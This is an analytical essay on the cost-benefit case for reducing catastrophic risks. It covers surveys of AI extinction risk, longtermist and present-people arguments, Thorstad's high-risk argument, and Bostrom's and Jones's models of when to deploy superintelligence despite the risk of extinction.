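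Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a more modest reason for ignoring some tiny probabilities, which is that our evidence is often too coarse to estimate them. This seems right about Pascal's Mugging, but it doesn't apply to asteroids, where the evidence supports quite small estimates. And if we can't distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, we have no particular reason to choose zero.

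Rejecting Monton's proposal creates a problem when the stakes are unlimited. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory must be reckless, timid or inconsistent in how it ranks options. A reckless theory ranks a tiny chance of a big enough prize above any sure thing, while a timid one may rank an option lower for being slightly riskier, even if it offers an enormously larger gain. People who count only those now alive can mostly set this problem aside, because at most 8 billion lives are at stake. Shulman and Thornley assume their programme would cut the risk by 1 in 1,000, which is far larger than the probabilities that cause the problem.

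### Current estimates

Shulman and Thornley's calculation uses a 17% risk of global catastrophe this century, based on figures that Toby Ord published around 2020. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, and gave figures of 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. These figures are now dated, particularly the one for AI. Forecasts from 2022 are dated too, since most came before ChatGPT's release that November.

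The best recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today, a much lower threshold than Shulman and Thornley's 5 billion. If AI can match the best humans at nearly everything by 2030, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%. The earlier dates matter most for the present-people case, because a catastrophe in the 2090s would mainly kill people who have not yet been born.

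If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100. That leaves roughly five percentage points for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else, although subtracting one median from another gives only an approximation. The categories also overlap. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI and another under engineered pandemics, so adding separate estimates like Ord's can count the same disaster twice.

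The 81 years without a nuclear war since 1945 are limited evidence about its probability. Even if the risk had been 1% every year, there would have been a 44% chance of avoiding war for that long. Yet a 1% yearly risk implies a 63% chance of war over a century, while Ord's estimate for a full-scale war is 5%. There is no record of engineered pandemics on this scale, so forecasters have to reason from what biologists can do and who might want to misuse those abilities.

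Estimates of the danger from AI vary even more, partly because surveys ask different people different questions.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI | 5% |
| 11 people sceptical of AI risk, 2023 | More than 60% of humanity dying within five years, before 2100 | 1% |
| 11 people concerned about AI risk, 2023 | The same | 32% |
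| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | AI killing over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | The same | 10% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the AI researchers' average was 16.2%, so a minority gave very high answers. The sceptical and concerned groups come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a study that brought together people who strongly disagreed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two prominent specialists' estimates of the chance of catastrophe: 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in 2023, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the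 AI company Anthropic.

The safety leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%. As *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* acknowledges, people who work on a danger have usually already decided that it is serious. "Disempowerment" also doesn't have to mean death. A reader's comment below the survey quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that about half of the people now alive would die if AI took control. If the whole 25% risk consisted of such takeovers, the expected deaths would be 1 billion instead of 2 billion.

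The same reader also cites a 2022 tournament in which forecasters estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The middle 90% of the answers ran from about one in a million to 37%, even without the seven people who answered zero. Members of the public seem to have no stable estimate. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) describes a survey in which their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 750,000 times lower, or about 1 in 15 million, when they answered in the form "1 in X". With 8 billion people alive, the first estimate implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530.

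This much disagreement does not justify assuming that the risk is low. Someone who gives 90% weight to the sceptics' estimate of 1% and 10% to the concerned group's 32% should put the risk at about 4%. That average depends heavily on how much weight the concerned group gets, which we cannot determine from the surveys.

### Whether spending lowers the risk

The chance of a disaster is only half of what we need to know. The benefit of a precaution, in expected lives, is

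risk × share of the risk that the spending removes × number of people

It can therefore be better to spend money on a smaller risk first. If one danger poses a 10% risk and a programme removes a thousandth of that risk, the programme saves 800,000 expected lives. If another poses a 0.1% risk and the same money removes half of it, the money saves 4 million. Jones's condition for spending nothing also depends on both the size of the risk and how much the spending reduces it.

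With asteroids, we understand the second factor fairly well. Astronomers know how many objects a telescope should find, and NASA has tested a way of deflecting one. With AI, even the people most worried about the danger are unsure what would help. Attendees at the safety leaders' meeting broadly agreed that the field lacked talented people more than money. If so, extra funding might achieve little at first. In the survey, only 15% chose technical research as one of the areas that most needed significantly more resources, and advocacy and government policy were more popular.

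A programme meant to reduce a risk can also increase it. Suppose a programme has a 10% chance of halving a 1% risk and otherwise does nothing, so that on average it lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points. If it also has an 8% chance of raising the risk by half, perhaps by speeding up a dangerous technology, the average reduction falls to 0.01 percentage points. This moderate change in our view of the programme cuts its value by four-fifths, even though our estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

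For cheap measures, uncertainty about what works can matter more than the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group about the size of the risk. On Shulman and Thornley's harshest assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety has to lower the decade's risk by about 1 in 50,000 to justify its cost. The sceptics' 1% risk, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 0.13% a decade, so the money would have to remove about 1.5% of that risk. On the concerned group's estimate, it would have to remove about 0.05%. Only someone whose estimate is close to the lowest in the 2022 tournament could reject the spending just because the risk is so small. If the risk were one in a million, removing it completely would be worth $3.3 billion to Americans, a third of what the measures cost.

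## Does the case need future generations?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked which difference in badness is greater, the one between peace and the first war or the one between the two wars. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. If we count only those deaths, the second difference is 1/99 as large as the first. Parfit expected most people to think the first difference greater, but he thought the second was far greater, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and humanity might then go on for a very long time.

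Nobody has to settle this question to accept the case based on people alive today, since a given chance of either war means almost the same number of expected deaths. But the answer affects which precautions are worth paying for and how much to spend on them.

### How most people compare the outcomes

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 1,251 people in Britain a version of Parfit's question. They lowered the death toll of the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more believable. If only deaths count, the second step, from 80% dead to extinction, is then a quarter as bad as the first. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who put them in the expected order then said which step was worse. In the plain version of the question, only 50 out of 213 chose the step to extinction.

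Other participants saw one of four altered versions. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the third, participants read a reminder that humanity could still have a long future if anyone survived. In the fourth, they read that, unless everybody died, humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The researchers then repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans.

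| Version of the question | Britain: step to extinction is larger | United States: step to extinction is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| A wonderful future if anyone survives | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the plain version are too large to attribute to chance, except the American result for sterility. Among Oxford students, 37% chose the step to extinction in the plain version and 77% chose it in the version where the future would be wonderful. Among people who considered existential risk the most important cause, 86% chose it even in the plain version, though only 28 people answered that question. No other research group appears to have repeated the comparison.

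Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and forget about the long term. That seems likely, although the reminder told participants what to think about, so some may simply have followed it. About a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans still thought the first step was larger even when extinction would mean losing a wonderful future. People who think this way have a good reason to prevent catastrophes, but it is mostly the one in the present-people case.

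Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that about two-thirds of their American and Chinese participants said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. But when 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

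### Dying out and being extinct

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short, but philosophers disagree about whether the condition is bad.

On what Torres calls equivalence views, the harm of dying out is the only bad thing about extinction, so badness rises with the death toll only until everyone is dead. On further-loss views, the badness jumps at that point, because something more is lost when no people are left. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, but nearly all of them still object to killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, would accept extinction only if people chose to stop having children. So people in all three camps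 can accept the present-people case, which relies only on the harm of dying out.

The camps disagree about a case in which everyone freely decides not to have children and humanity dies out over the next 120 years or so. The philosopher Jan Narveson, who holds a person-affecting view, sees nothing bad in this and concludes that we have no duty to keep humanity going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a contractualist, argues that if a principle allowing extinction had no unwanted effects on people now alive, nobody could reasonably reject it, and the extinction would not be wrong. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian who thought that the total amount of happiness matters, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

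The person-affecting view is attractive because a loss seems to require someone who loses. But it implies that, apart from any effects on the last generation, the end of humanity is no loss, however good the next million years would have been. Ordinary opinion does not strongly support either side. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

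Someone with a person-affecting view can also count some people who are not yet alive. Children will be born over the next ten years whatever governments do about catastrophes, and dying in one would be bad for them too. In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, adding these children raises the benefit of the American programme by a quarter.

For longtermists, the further loss is mostly the people who would never be born. Torres cites an early estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion people would be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years, its population stayed at its size when he wrote, and people lived for 100 years on average.

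Other philosophers find extinction bad for reasons that don't depend on the number of future people. Samuel Scheffler argues that to value something is partly to want it to last, and extinction would end singing, friendship, jokes and everything else that depends on people. Some writers object that extinction would leave projects unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. Toby Ord adds that some 10,000 generations have each passed the world on to the next, and we might owe it to them to do the same. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, notes that several theorists have recently defended values of this kind, which concern the existence of humanity itself as well as the welfare of future lives.

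Such losses might count within the present-people case, because people now alive care about what happens after they die, and perhaps it is bad for them if nothing they worked for survives. Suppose extinction makes each of 8 billion deaths 1% worse for this reason. That is as bad as 80 million extra deaths, which doubles Parfit's second step from 80 million deaths to 160 million. But for the second step to be as large as the first, extinction would have to make each death about 98% worse. Few people care about the survival of their projects almost as much as about their own lives, so Parfit's conclusion seems to need future people, or a value that doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

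Extinction might also be more frightening than other disasters. In hard times people comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world, and Torres points out that this comfort would be gone. Scheffler thinks that if we knew humanity was about to end, many of us would stop caring about much of what gives our lives value. This suffering would fall on people now alive, so it counts even if we leave out future generations, though a sudden catastrophe would leave little time for it.

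### Does the argument from the future prove too much?

Shulman and Thornley object that the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. On one estimate, 625 quadrillion people could eventually be born, so lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 625 million expected lives. The same reduction would save only eight expected lives if we count only people now alive.

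A government that accepted the larger figure could justify almost any expense. Shulman and Thornley suggest it might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a very small risk. It might build colonies deep underground, permanently cut off from everyone else, and train the residents to rebuild civilization. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Very strict rules on new technology could also deprive people now alive of some cures for their diseases, and voters would not keep such a government in office.

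Ord disagrees that longtermism requires extreme sacrifices. Most of us believe that people matter equally wherever they live without concluding that everyone must give up nearly everything for foreigners, and we need not draw a similar conclusion from believing that people matter equally whenever they live. A moral theory can include limits on how much people must sacrifice, and stricter limits on what a government may force on some people for the benefit of others. Longtermists who draft policies can also leave out ideas that no electorate would accept. Ord suggests that the world might eventually spend 1% of its income on protecting humanity's future, which is hardly an extreme sacrifice, though it is about eight times the share of American income that Shulman and Thornley's programme would take.

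Shulman and Thornley answer that they are criticizing one argument, which starts from the enormous number of good lives the future could contain. They accept that other arguments for protecting the future may justify only sensible precautions. But a government can't use those arguments to work out how much a precaution must lower the risk, per billion dollars, to be worth funding. Ord's 1% has the same weakness, since it is his judgement of what is reasonable and doesn't follow from any count of future lives. He seems right that longtermists can avoid overshooting, but they have to add limits from elsewhere in ethics or politics to do so, and a finance ministry would still need a way to turn those limits into a budget.

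It is harder to say what voters would accept. In one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, the median answer from American participants was that 11% of the world's income should go to reducing the risk of extinction. That would be a heavy burden, and far more than Ord asks for. But the participants gave up nothing by answering, and people who had to rank the issue against healthcare and schools put it near the bottom.

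### How much safety would be lost?

Shulman and Thornley think a government that funded every precaution that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave the future overwhelming weight. Their first reason is that both governments would begin with the same measures. Research on AI safety and systems for detecting new pathogens are good ways to prevent extinction and also cheap ways to save people now alive.

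Their second reason is that precautions make one another less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a detection network would halve the second. Either measure alone lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second lowers it by only another quarter of a point. The measures that only a longtermist would pay for come last, after cheaper ones have already removed part of the danger.

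This is plausible, but nobody has measured how quickly the returns diminish. Even on Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate, their programme would leave almost three-quarters of the decade's risk. Other measures might pass the same test and lower the risk further, but we don't know how much further more spending could lower it.

"Almost as much" also means something different to a longtermist. Suppose the more demanding policy would lower the risk of extinction by only another 0.01 percentage points. That reduction is worth 800,000 expected lives if only people now alive count, and 62.5 trillion if all 625 quadrillion possible people do. A longtermist who takes the larger figure seriously will not think the gap between the policies is small enough to ignore.

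Shulman and Thornley have a better, political reply to this person. A policy that voters would soon reverse protects nobody for long. If people suspect that longtermists in power would sacrifice them for the future, they may keep longtermists out of power and lose precautions that would have benefited everybody. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to commit to cost-benefit analysis in politics and not push privately for more than it supports. Longtermists may still try to persuade their fellow citizens to care more about the future.

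### Where the two cases disagree

Refuges are the clearest example of a precaution that a longtermist would buy but a government concerned only with present people would not. They are large shelters equipped so that the people inside can survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Suppose a refuge holds 1,000 people, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a catastrophe will kill everybody outside while it is in use. It saves one expected life, worth about $10 million, which would cover little of the cost of building and staffing it. But if the survivors could restore the population, the refuge would also have a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving the whole human future, and that chance is worth 625 trillion expected lives on the estimate above.

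Many people alive today are willing to pay something for the sake of future generations, and Shulman and Thornley argue that a cost-benefit analysis should include that willingness. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough to build extensive ones. American agencies have counted this kind of generosity before. When the Justice Department assessed a rule on access for disabled people, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

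Economists sometimes leave such generosity out because people who care about the benefits to others usually also care about the costs those others bear, and the two cancel. That reason does not apply here, since future generations will not pay for our refuges.

The $5 is an illustration, though, and it may be hard to raise people's willingness to pay. Shulman and Thornley are encouraged by the experiment in which a reminder about the long term changed many people's answers. But when Coleman and colleagues gave some Americans a 10 to 15 minute lesson on multiplying the chance of an event by its consequences, it did not change how they ranked extinction against other issues. The lesson was not about future generations, so an appeal to future generations might do better, but changing someone's answer to a thought experiment is easier than changing what they want their taxes to pay for.

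The two cases can also rank dangers differently. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a nuclear war that would kill 5 billion people and leave the survivors to rebuild. The second removes a 1-in-10,000 chance that AI will kill everyone. If the government counts only present people, it should choose the first, which prevents 5 million expected deaths compared with 800,000 for the second. A longtermist would probably choose the second, because only extinction threatens the 625 quadrillion future people.

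With a fixed budget, then, longtermists would move some money from preventing nuclear war to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics. Shulman and Thornley expect this to make little difference to existential risk, since a government that cared only about present people would already have funded the best work on AI and pandemics. Longtermists also have their own reasons to fear a nuclear war that humanity survives, because it could leave survivors with worse societies or more exposed to the next catastrophe.

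People also disagree about who counts as human. Torres points out that some longtermists use "humanity" to include any descendants of ours with a similar moral status, even artificial ones. If a machine of that kind killed everyone and took our place, humanity in this sense would not be extinct. For someone who counts the interests of people now alive, the replacement makes no difference, because 8 billion people would still have lost their lives.

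Counting future people can also change how much to spend. In Jones's model, adding one future generation raises the best amount to spend from 15.8% of GDP a year to 29.5%. Working backwards through his equations shows that the value at stake has to become about 3.7 times as large to produce that increase. Spending grows more slowly than the stakes because each further dollar removes less risk and is harder for people to give up.

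Once we count all ten years of costs, the extra generation alone raises the best share of GDP to spend each year at Jones's baseline from zero to about 5%, so the answer changes even without counting quadrillions of future people.

### If the danger never goes away

Longtermists often say both that the risk of extinction is high and that preventing it is enormously valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first claim weakens the second. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, it probably won't last long, so there is less of a future to save.

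In his simplest model, each century of human life has the same value, v, and each brings the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% in every century, but 499 if the risk is 0.2%. The table shows how this affects the value of a precaution that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points only in the present century.

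| Risk in each century | Expected future, in centuries | Value of the precaution, in centuries | Present lives it saves, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.005 | 8 million |
| 2% | 49 | 0.05 | 8 million |
| 0.2% | 499 | 0.5 | 8 million |

If the value of each century grows linearly, the precaution is worth a hundred times less to a longtermist when the risk is 20% a century than when it is 0.2%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 50 present centuries at 0.2%, and half a present century at 20%. Growth in the value of later centuries makes the precaution worth more at either level of risk, but a higher risk still makes it worth less.

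Longtermists can avoid this problem by supposing that we live in what Sagan called a "time of perils", which will soon end. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one until the end of the weekend and the other for a year. The first should try hard to survive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left. If humanity faces a 20% risk in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts for twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century.

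Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so soon or so far. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how that would cut the risk a hundredfold. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but not obviously from a hostile AI or an engineered disease that could travel there too. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more persuasively that richer societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that most of the danger comes from new technology, not consumption, and that governments may not spend as sensibly as the model assumes. He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by helping to manage other risks. Many longtermists would rely on that possibility, so his case against them is incomplete.

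The argument weakens the present-people case much less than the longtermist one, because people now alive would live only a few more decades anyway. Suppose someone would otherwise live for another 40 years, and the risk of extinction is 20% a century, spread evenly. That risk shortens their expected remaining life by less than two years, to about 38. Saving this person from a catastrophe today is therefore worth only about 4% less than it would be with no later danger. In the longtermist calculation, raising the risk from 0.2% to 20% a century removes more than 99% of the future's value.

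Growiec and Prettner expect a danger of extinction to make people more impatient, but this effect should be mild here too. A loss of two years gives someone with 40 years left only a weak reason to stop caring about safety.

A higher risk can strengthen the case based on people alive today. If a programme removes a tenth of the danger, it prevents up to 160 million deaths when the risk is 20%, and up to 16 million when it is 2%. In Thorstad's simplest model, the longtermist value of removing a tenth of the danger is the same in both cases. He accepts that some precautions may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and says that his argument does little to challenge those. Longtermists who expect the danger to stay at 20% a century have particular reason to care about these benefits, because on their assumptions surviving this century is worth only about five centuries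 of human life, and the people now alive account for a substantial part of that.

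## Can the same reasoning favour taking the risk?

If the lives of people now alive are reason enough to prevent a catastrophe, then what those people would gain from a dangerous technology must count too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He considers only the interests of people now alive and finds that they may do best if someone builds it fairly soon, even at a considerable risk that it kills everyone.

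Bostrom starts from the point that nobody now alive is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some great change in medicine the rest of us will die within decades. Superintelligence might find cures for all diseases and ways to reverse ageing. Bostrom compares building it to a risky operation for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers have. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it a small daily risk adds up until the disease kills them.

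### Deaths or years of life

Counting deaths doesn't help the patient decide whether to have the operation, because the patient dies once either way, and the same is true of humanity. When a catastrophe kills 8 billion people, they lose the years they would otherwise have had, which Bostrom puts at 40 each on average. If the catastrophe is bad for them because they lose those years, gaining years must be good for them, and we have to compare the years lost with the years gained.

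Bostrom's simplest model does this for a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He assumes that success would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

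(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as the years we have now, it would be 67%.

### What a year's delay costs

Few people propose never building superintelligence, and waiting might make it safer. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of humanity. If building it successfully would immediately end all these deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as it allowed.

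The exact figure is a little lower, because the people who die during the delay might have died in the launch anyway. If the risk is 10%, the delay has to cut it by about 0.7 percentage points, or 7% of its original level. If the risk is 1%, the delay has to cut it by more than three-quarters, which is a lot for one year's research to achieve. If success prevented only half of all deaths, half the reduction would be enough. But the number of deaths a delay adds hardly depends on how long the new treatments take to reach everyone. If that took ten years, launching a year later would still add a year's deaths, at the end of the ten years.

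Bostrom's model of delay works in a similar way. Safety research shrinks the risk by a constant percentage each year, while people go on dying. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks. For a 40-year life expectancy, Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The second column of the table applies this formula, and the waiting times are Bostrom's.

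| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of itself | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety progress is very slow, launching early is usually better because waiting reduces the risk very little. When progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits are best when progress is between these extremes, and when a high risk falls slowly. In the model, the time to launch is when another year of waiting would do more harm than good, even if the launch is still dangerous. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the chance of killing everyone is still nearly one in five at that point.

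The result depends heavily on the 2.5% death rate, which gives the right average length of life but spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people now alive are unlikely to die soon. Applied to 8 billion people, it means 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the true number. If we use the actual rate of about 0.8% instead, the risk at which it is best to launch falls from 19% to about 6% when progress is 10% a year. Someone who starts from a 20% risk should then wait about ten years instead of eight months. Over very long delays, the model instead undercounts deaths. After a century it still has 8% of today's people alive, when almost all of them would be dead.

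### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

So far, a year of life a thousand years from now has counted as much as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes 1,400 more years worth about 33 of today's years and 40 more years worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much, and the highest acceptable risk for a now-or-never launch falls from 97% to 44%.

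If life after a successful launch is also better than life now, each year of waiting postpones the improvement, so impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner. But with a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately at a risk above about 34%, because waiting would improve the chance of reaching that future.

Extra years may also matter less the more of them a person has. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them today. Bostrom allows for this with a curve taken from research on how people value longer lives. The next table is drawn from his results, and each column adds one assumption to those before it.

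| Starting risk and yearly fall | All years count equally | 3% discount rate | Life after launch is twice as good | Extra years matter less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by 50% | 7 months | 7.5 months | none | 4.4 months |
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% | none | 29 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |

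The third row shows how unstable the answer can be. With a 50% risk that barely falls, the best wait goes from nothing to 29 years and back to nothing as we add two reasonable assumptions in turn. The curve for diminishing returns is also fairly mild. A person who followed it would refuse the coin toss but would accept a risk of almost 40% of dying today to double the value of the life ahead. Many people would want much better odds, and a steeper curve that reflected this would mean longer waits.

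### A short pause before launch

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Until superintelligence exists, researchers must work on weaker systems that may differ from it in important ways. Once it exists, they can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress just before launch, followed by diminishing returns.

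In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the technology is ready now. The risk shrinks by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 5%, the best pause is 3.6 months. If it starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which cuts the risk nearly in half. If it starts at 80% or more, the best pause is 6.3 years. These pauses end exactly where the assumed phases end, so they depend on Bostrom's guess about how long the fast progress will last, for which he gives no measurements.

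Using safety tests to decide when to launch can work better than setting a fixed date. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so very dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly. The developer initially thinks the risk could be anything from 1% to 99%. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In a similar scenario with faster progress later, testing shortens the pause by two years, because the developer can launch early when the tests go well.

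Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he lets the decision-maker speed up development before the technology is ready, doing so is often best, because a year of safety research is worth more once the real system exists. But moving fast makes sense only if the later pause happens. The easiest pause to arrange is one in which the leading company uses up its lead over its rivals, which he puts at a few months at most. A longer pause would need governments, and he worries that a government ban might push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or become permanent. These worries are reasonable, but they also give us reason to doubt that developers who move fast will be able to pause when the technology is ready.

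### Growth instead of longer life

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks whether greater wealth could justify a risk of extinction. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year it runs, and society chooses how long to run it.

A year of life for the average American is worth about six times what that person consumes in a year. This multiple rises as people get richer and need extra money less. In Jones's model, society should run the AI until the multiple reaches the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk, a ratio of 10 in this case. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value.

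If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of about one in three. But if the value of extra consumption falls faster, so that wellbeing approaches a ceiling, the AI should run for much less time. In Jones's next case, today's wellbeing is 6 on a scale where infinite wealth would bring it to 7, and the AI should run for only four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the AI should never run in either case. Jones says he made up both yearly risk figures as illustrations.

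Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper, points out that in Jones's model the economy stops growing when the AI is off. If it instead kept growing at an ordinary 2% a year, the best length of time to run the AI would fall from 37 years to 15 in one case. Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, when the AI would bring growth of 30% a year. The effect on total welfare ranges from a loss of 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%, depending mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value and how heavily society discounts the future.

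Jones is cautious about taking the risk except when AI would lengthen people's lives. People who already have plenty gain little from more wealth but a lot from more years in which to enjoy what they have. Houlden explains one of the results with a simple case. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount their own future at 1%, so their remaining life is worth about 50 of today's years. Halving the death rate raises this to about 67. Even if extra wealth were worth almost nothing to them, they would gain on average from a gamble that would halve the death rate, provided the chance of extinction was less than 25%. So the case for taking a large risk depends mostly on how much AI would improve medicine.

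### Killing some to save the rest

Suppose someone offered to give 240 million people another 1,400 years of life by killing the other 7.76 billion today. Nearly everyone would call this monstrous. But in Bostrom's simple model it scores the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives another 1,400 years. Both give an average of 42 remaining years per person, slightly more than the current 40. Bostrom notes that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies.

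Killing all but 240 million people, with the survivors chosen by lottery, would give each person the same prospects as the gamble. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should then prefer the killing, since the survivors could rebuild. The later models have the same problem at lower risks. In those models, a launch at a 19% risk scores the same as killing 1.5 billion people so that the others can live far longer.

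Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He adds that the lottery would be unfair even if the chances were equal, because it would leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, and that killing people may be worse than allowing a technology to develop. The point about fairness is a good one. The last reply is less convincing for a company that launches a system it believes may well kill everyone, since the company would be doing much more than allowing the technology to develop.

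The objection is also a problem for supporters of precaution, who hold that a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone is as bad as 8 million deaths. They can't drop this equation just because they dislike its answer here. But they could say that it only measures how bad an outcome is, and that there are further limits on what anyone may do to other people for the sake of a better average.

### What people want besides a long life

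The models add up years of life, but people also want their children to flourish and the world to go on after them. Bostrom expects concern for family to make little difference overall, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one to save their parents. He leaves wishes about future generations for another paper. He has said he doesn't think only the interests of existing people matter, and he regards his analysis as part of a fuller view.

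Even a weak wish for humanity to survive can justify a much longer wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic model is after about 9 years, when the risk is 32% and people can expect 774 more years of life. If they would give up a tenth of those years to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%.

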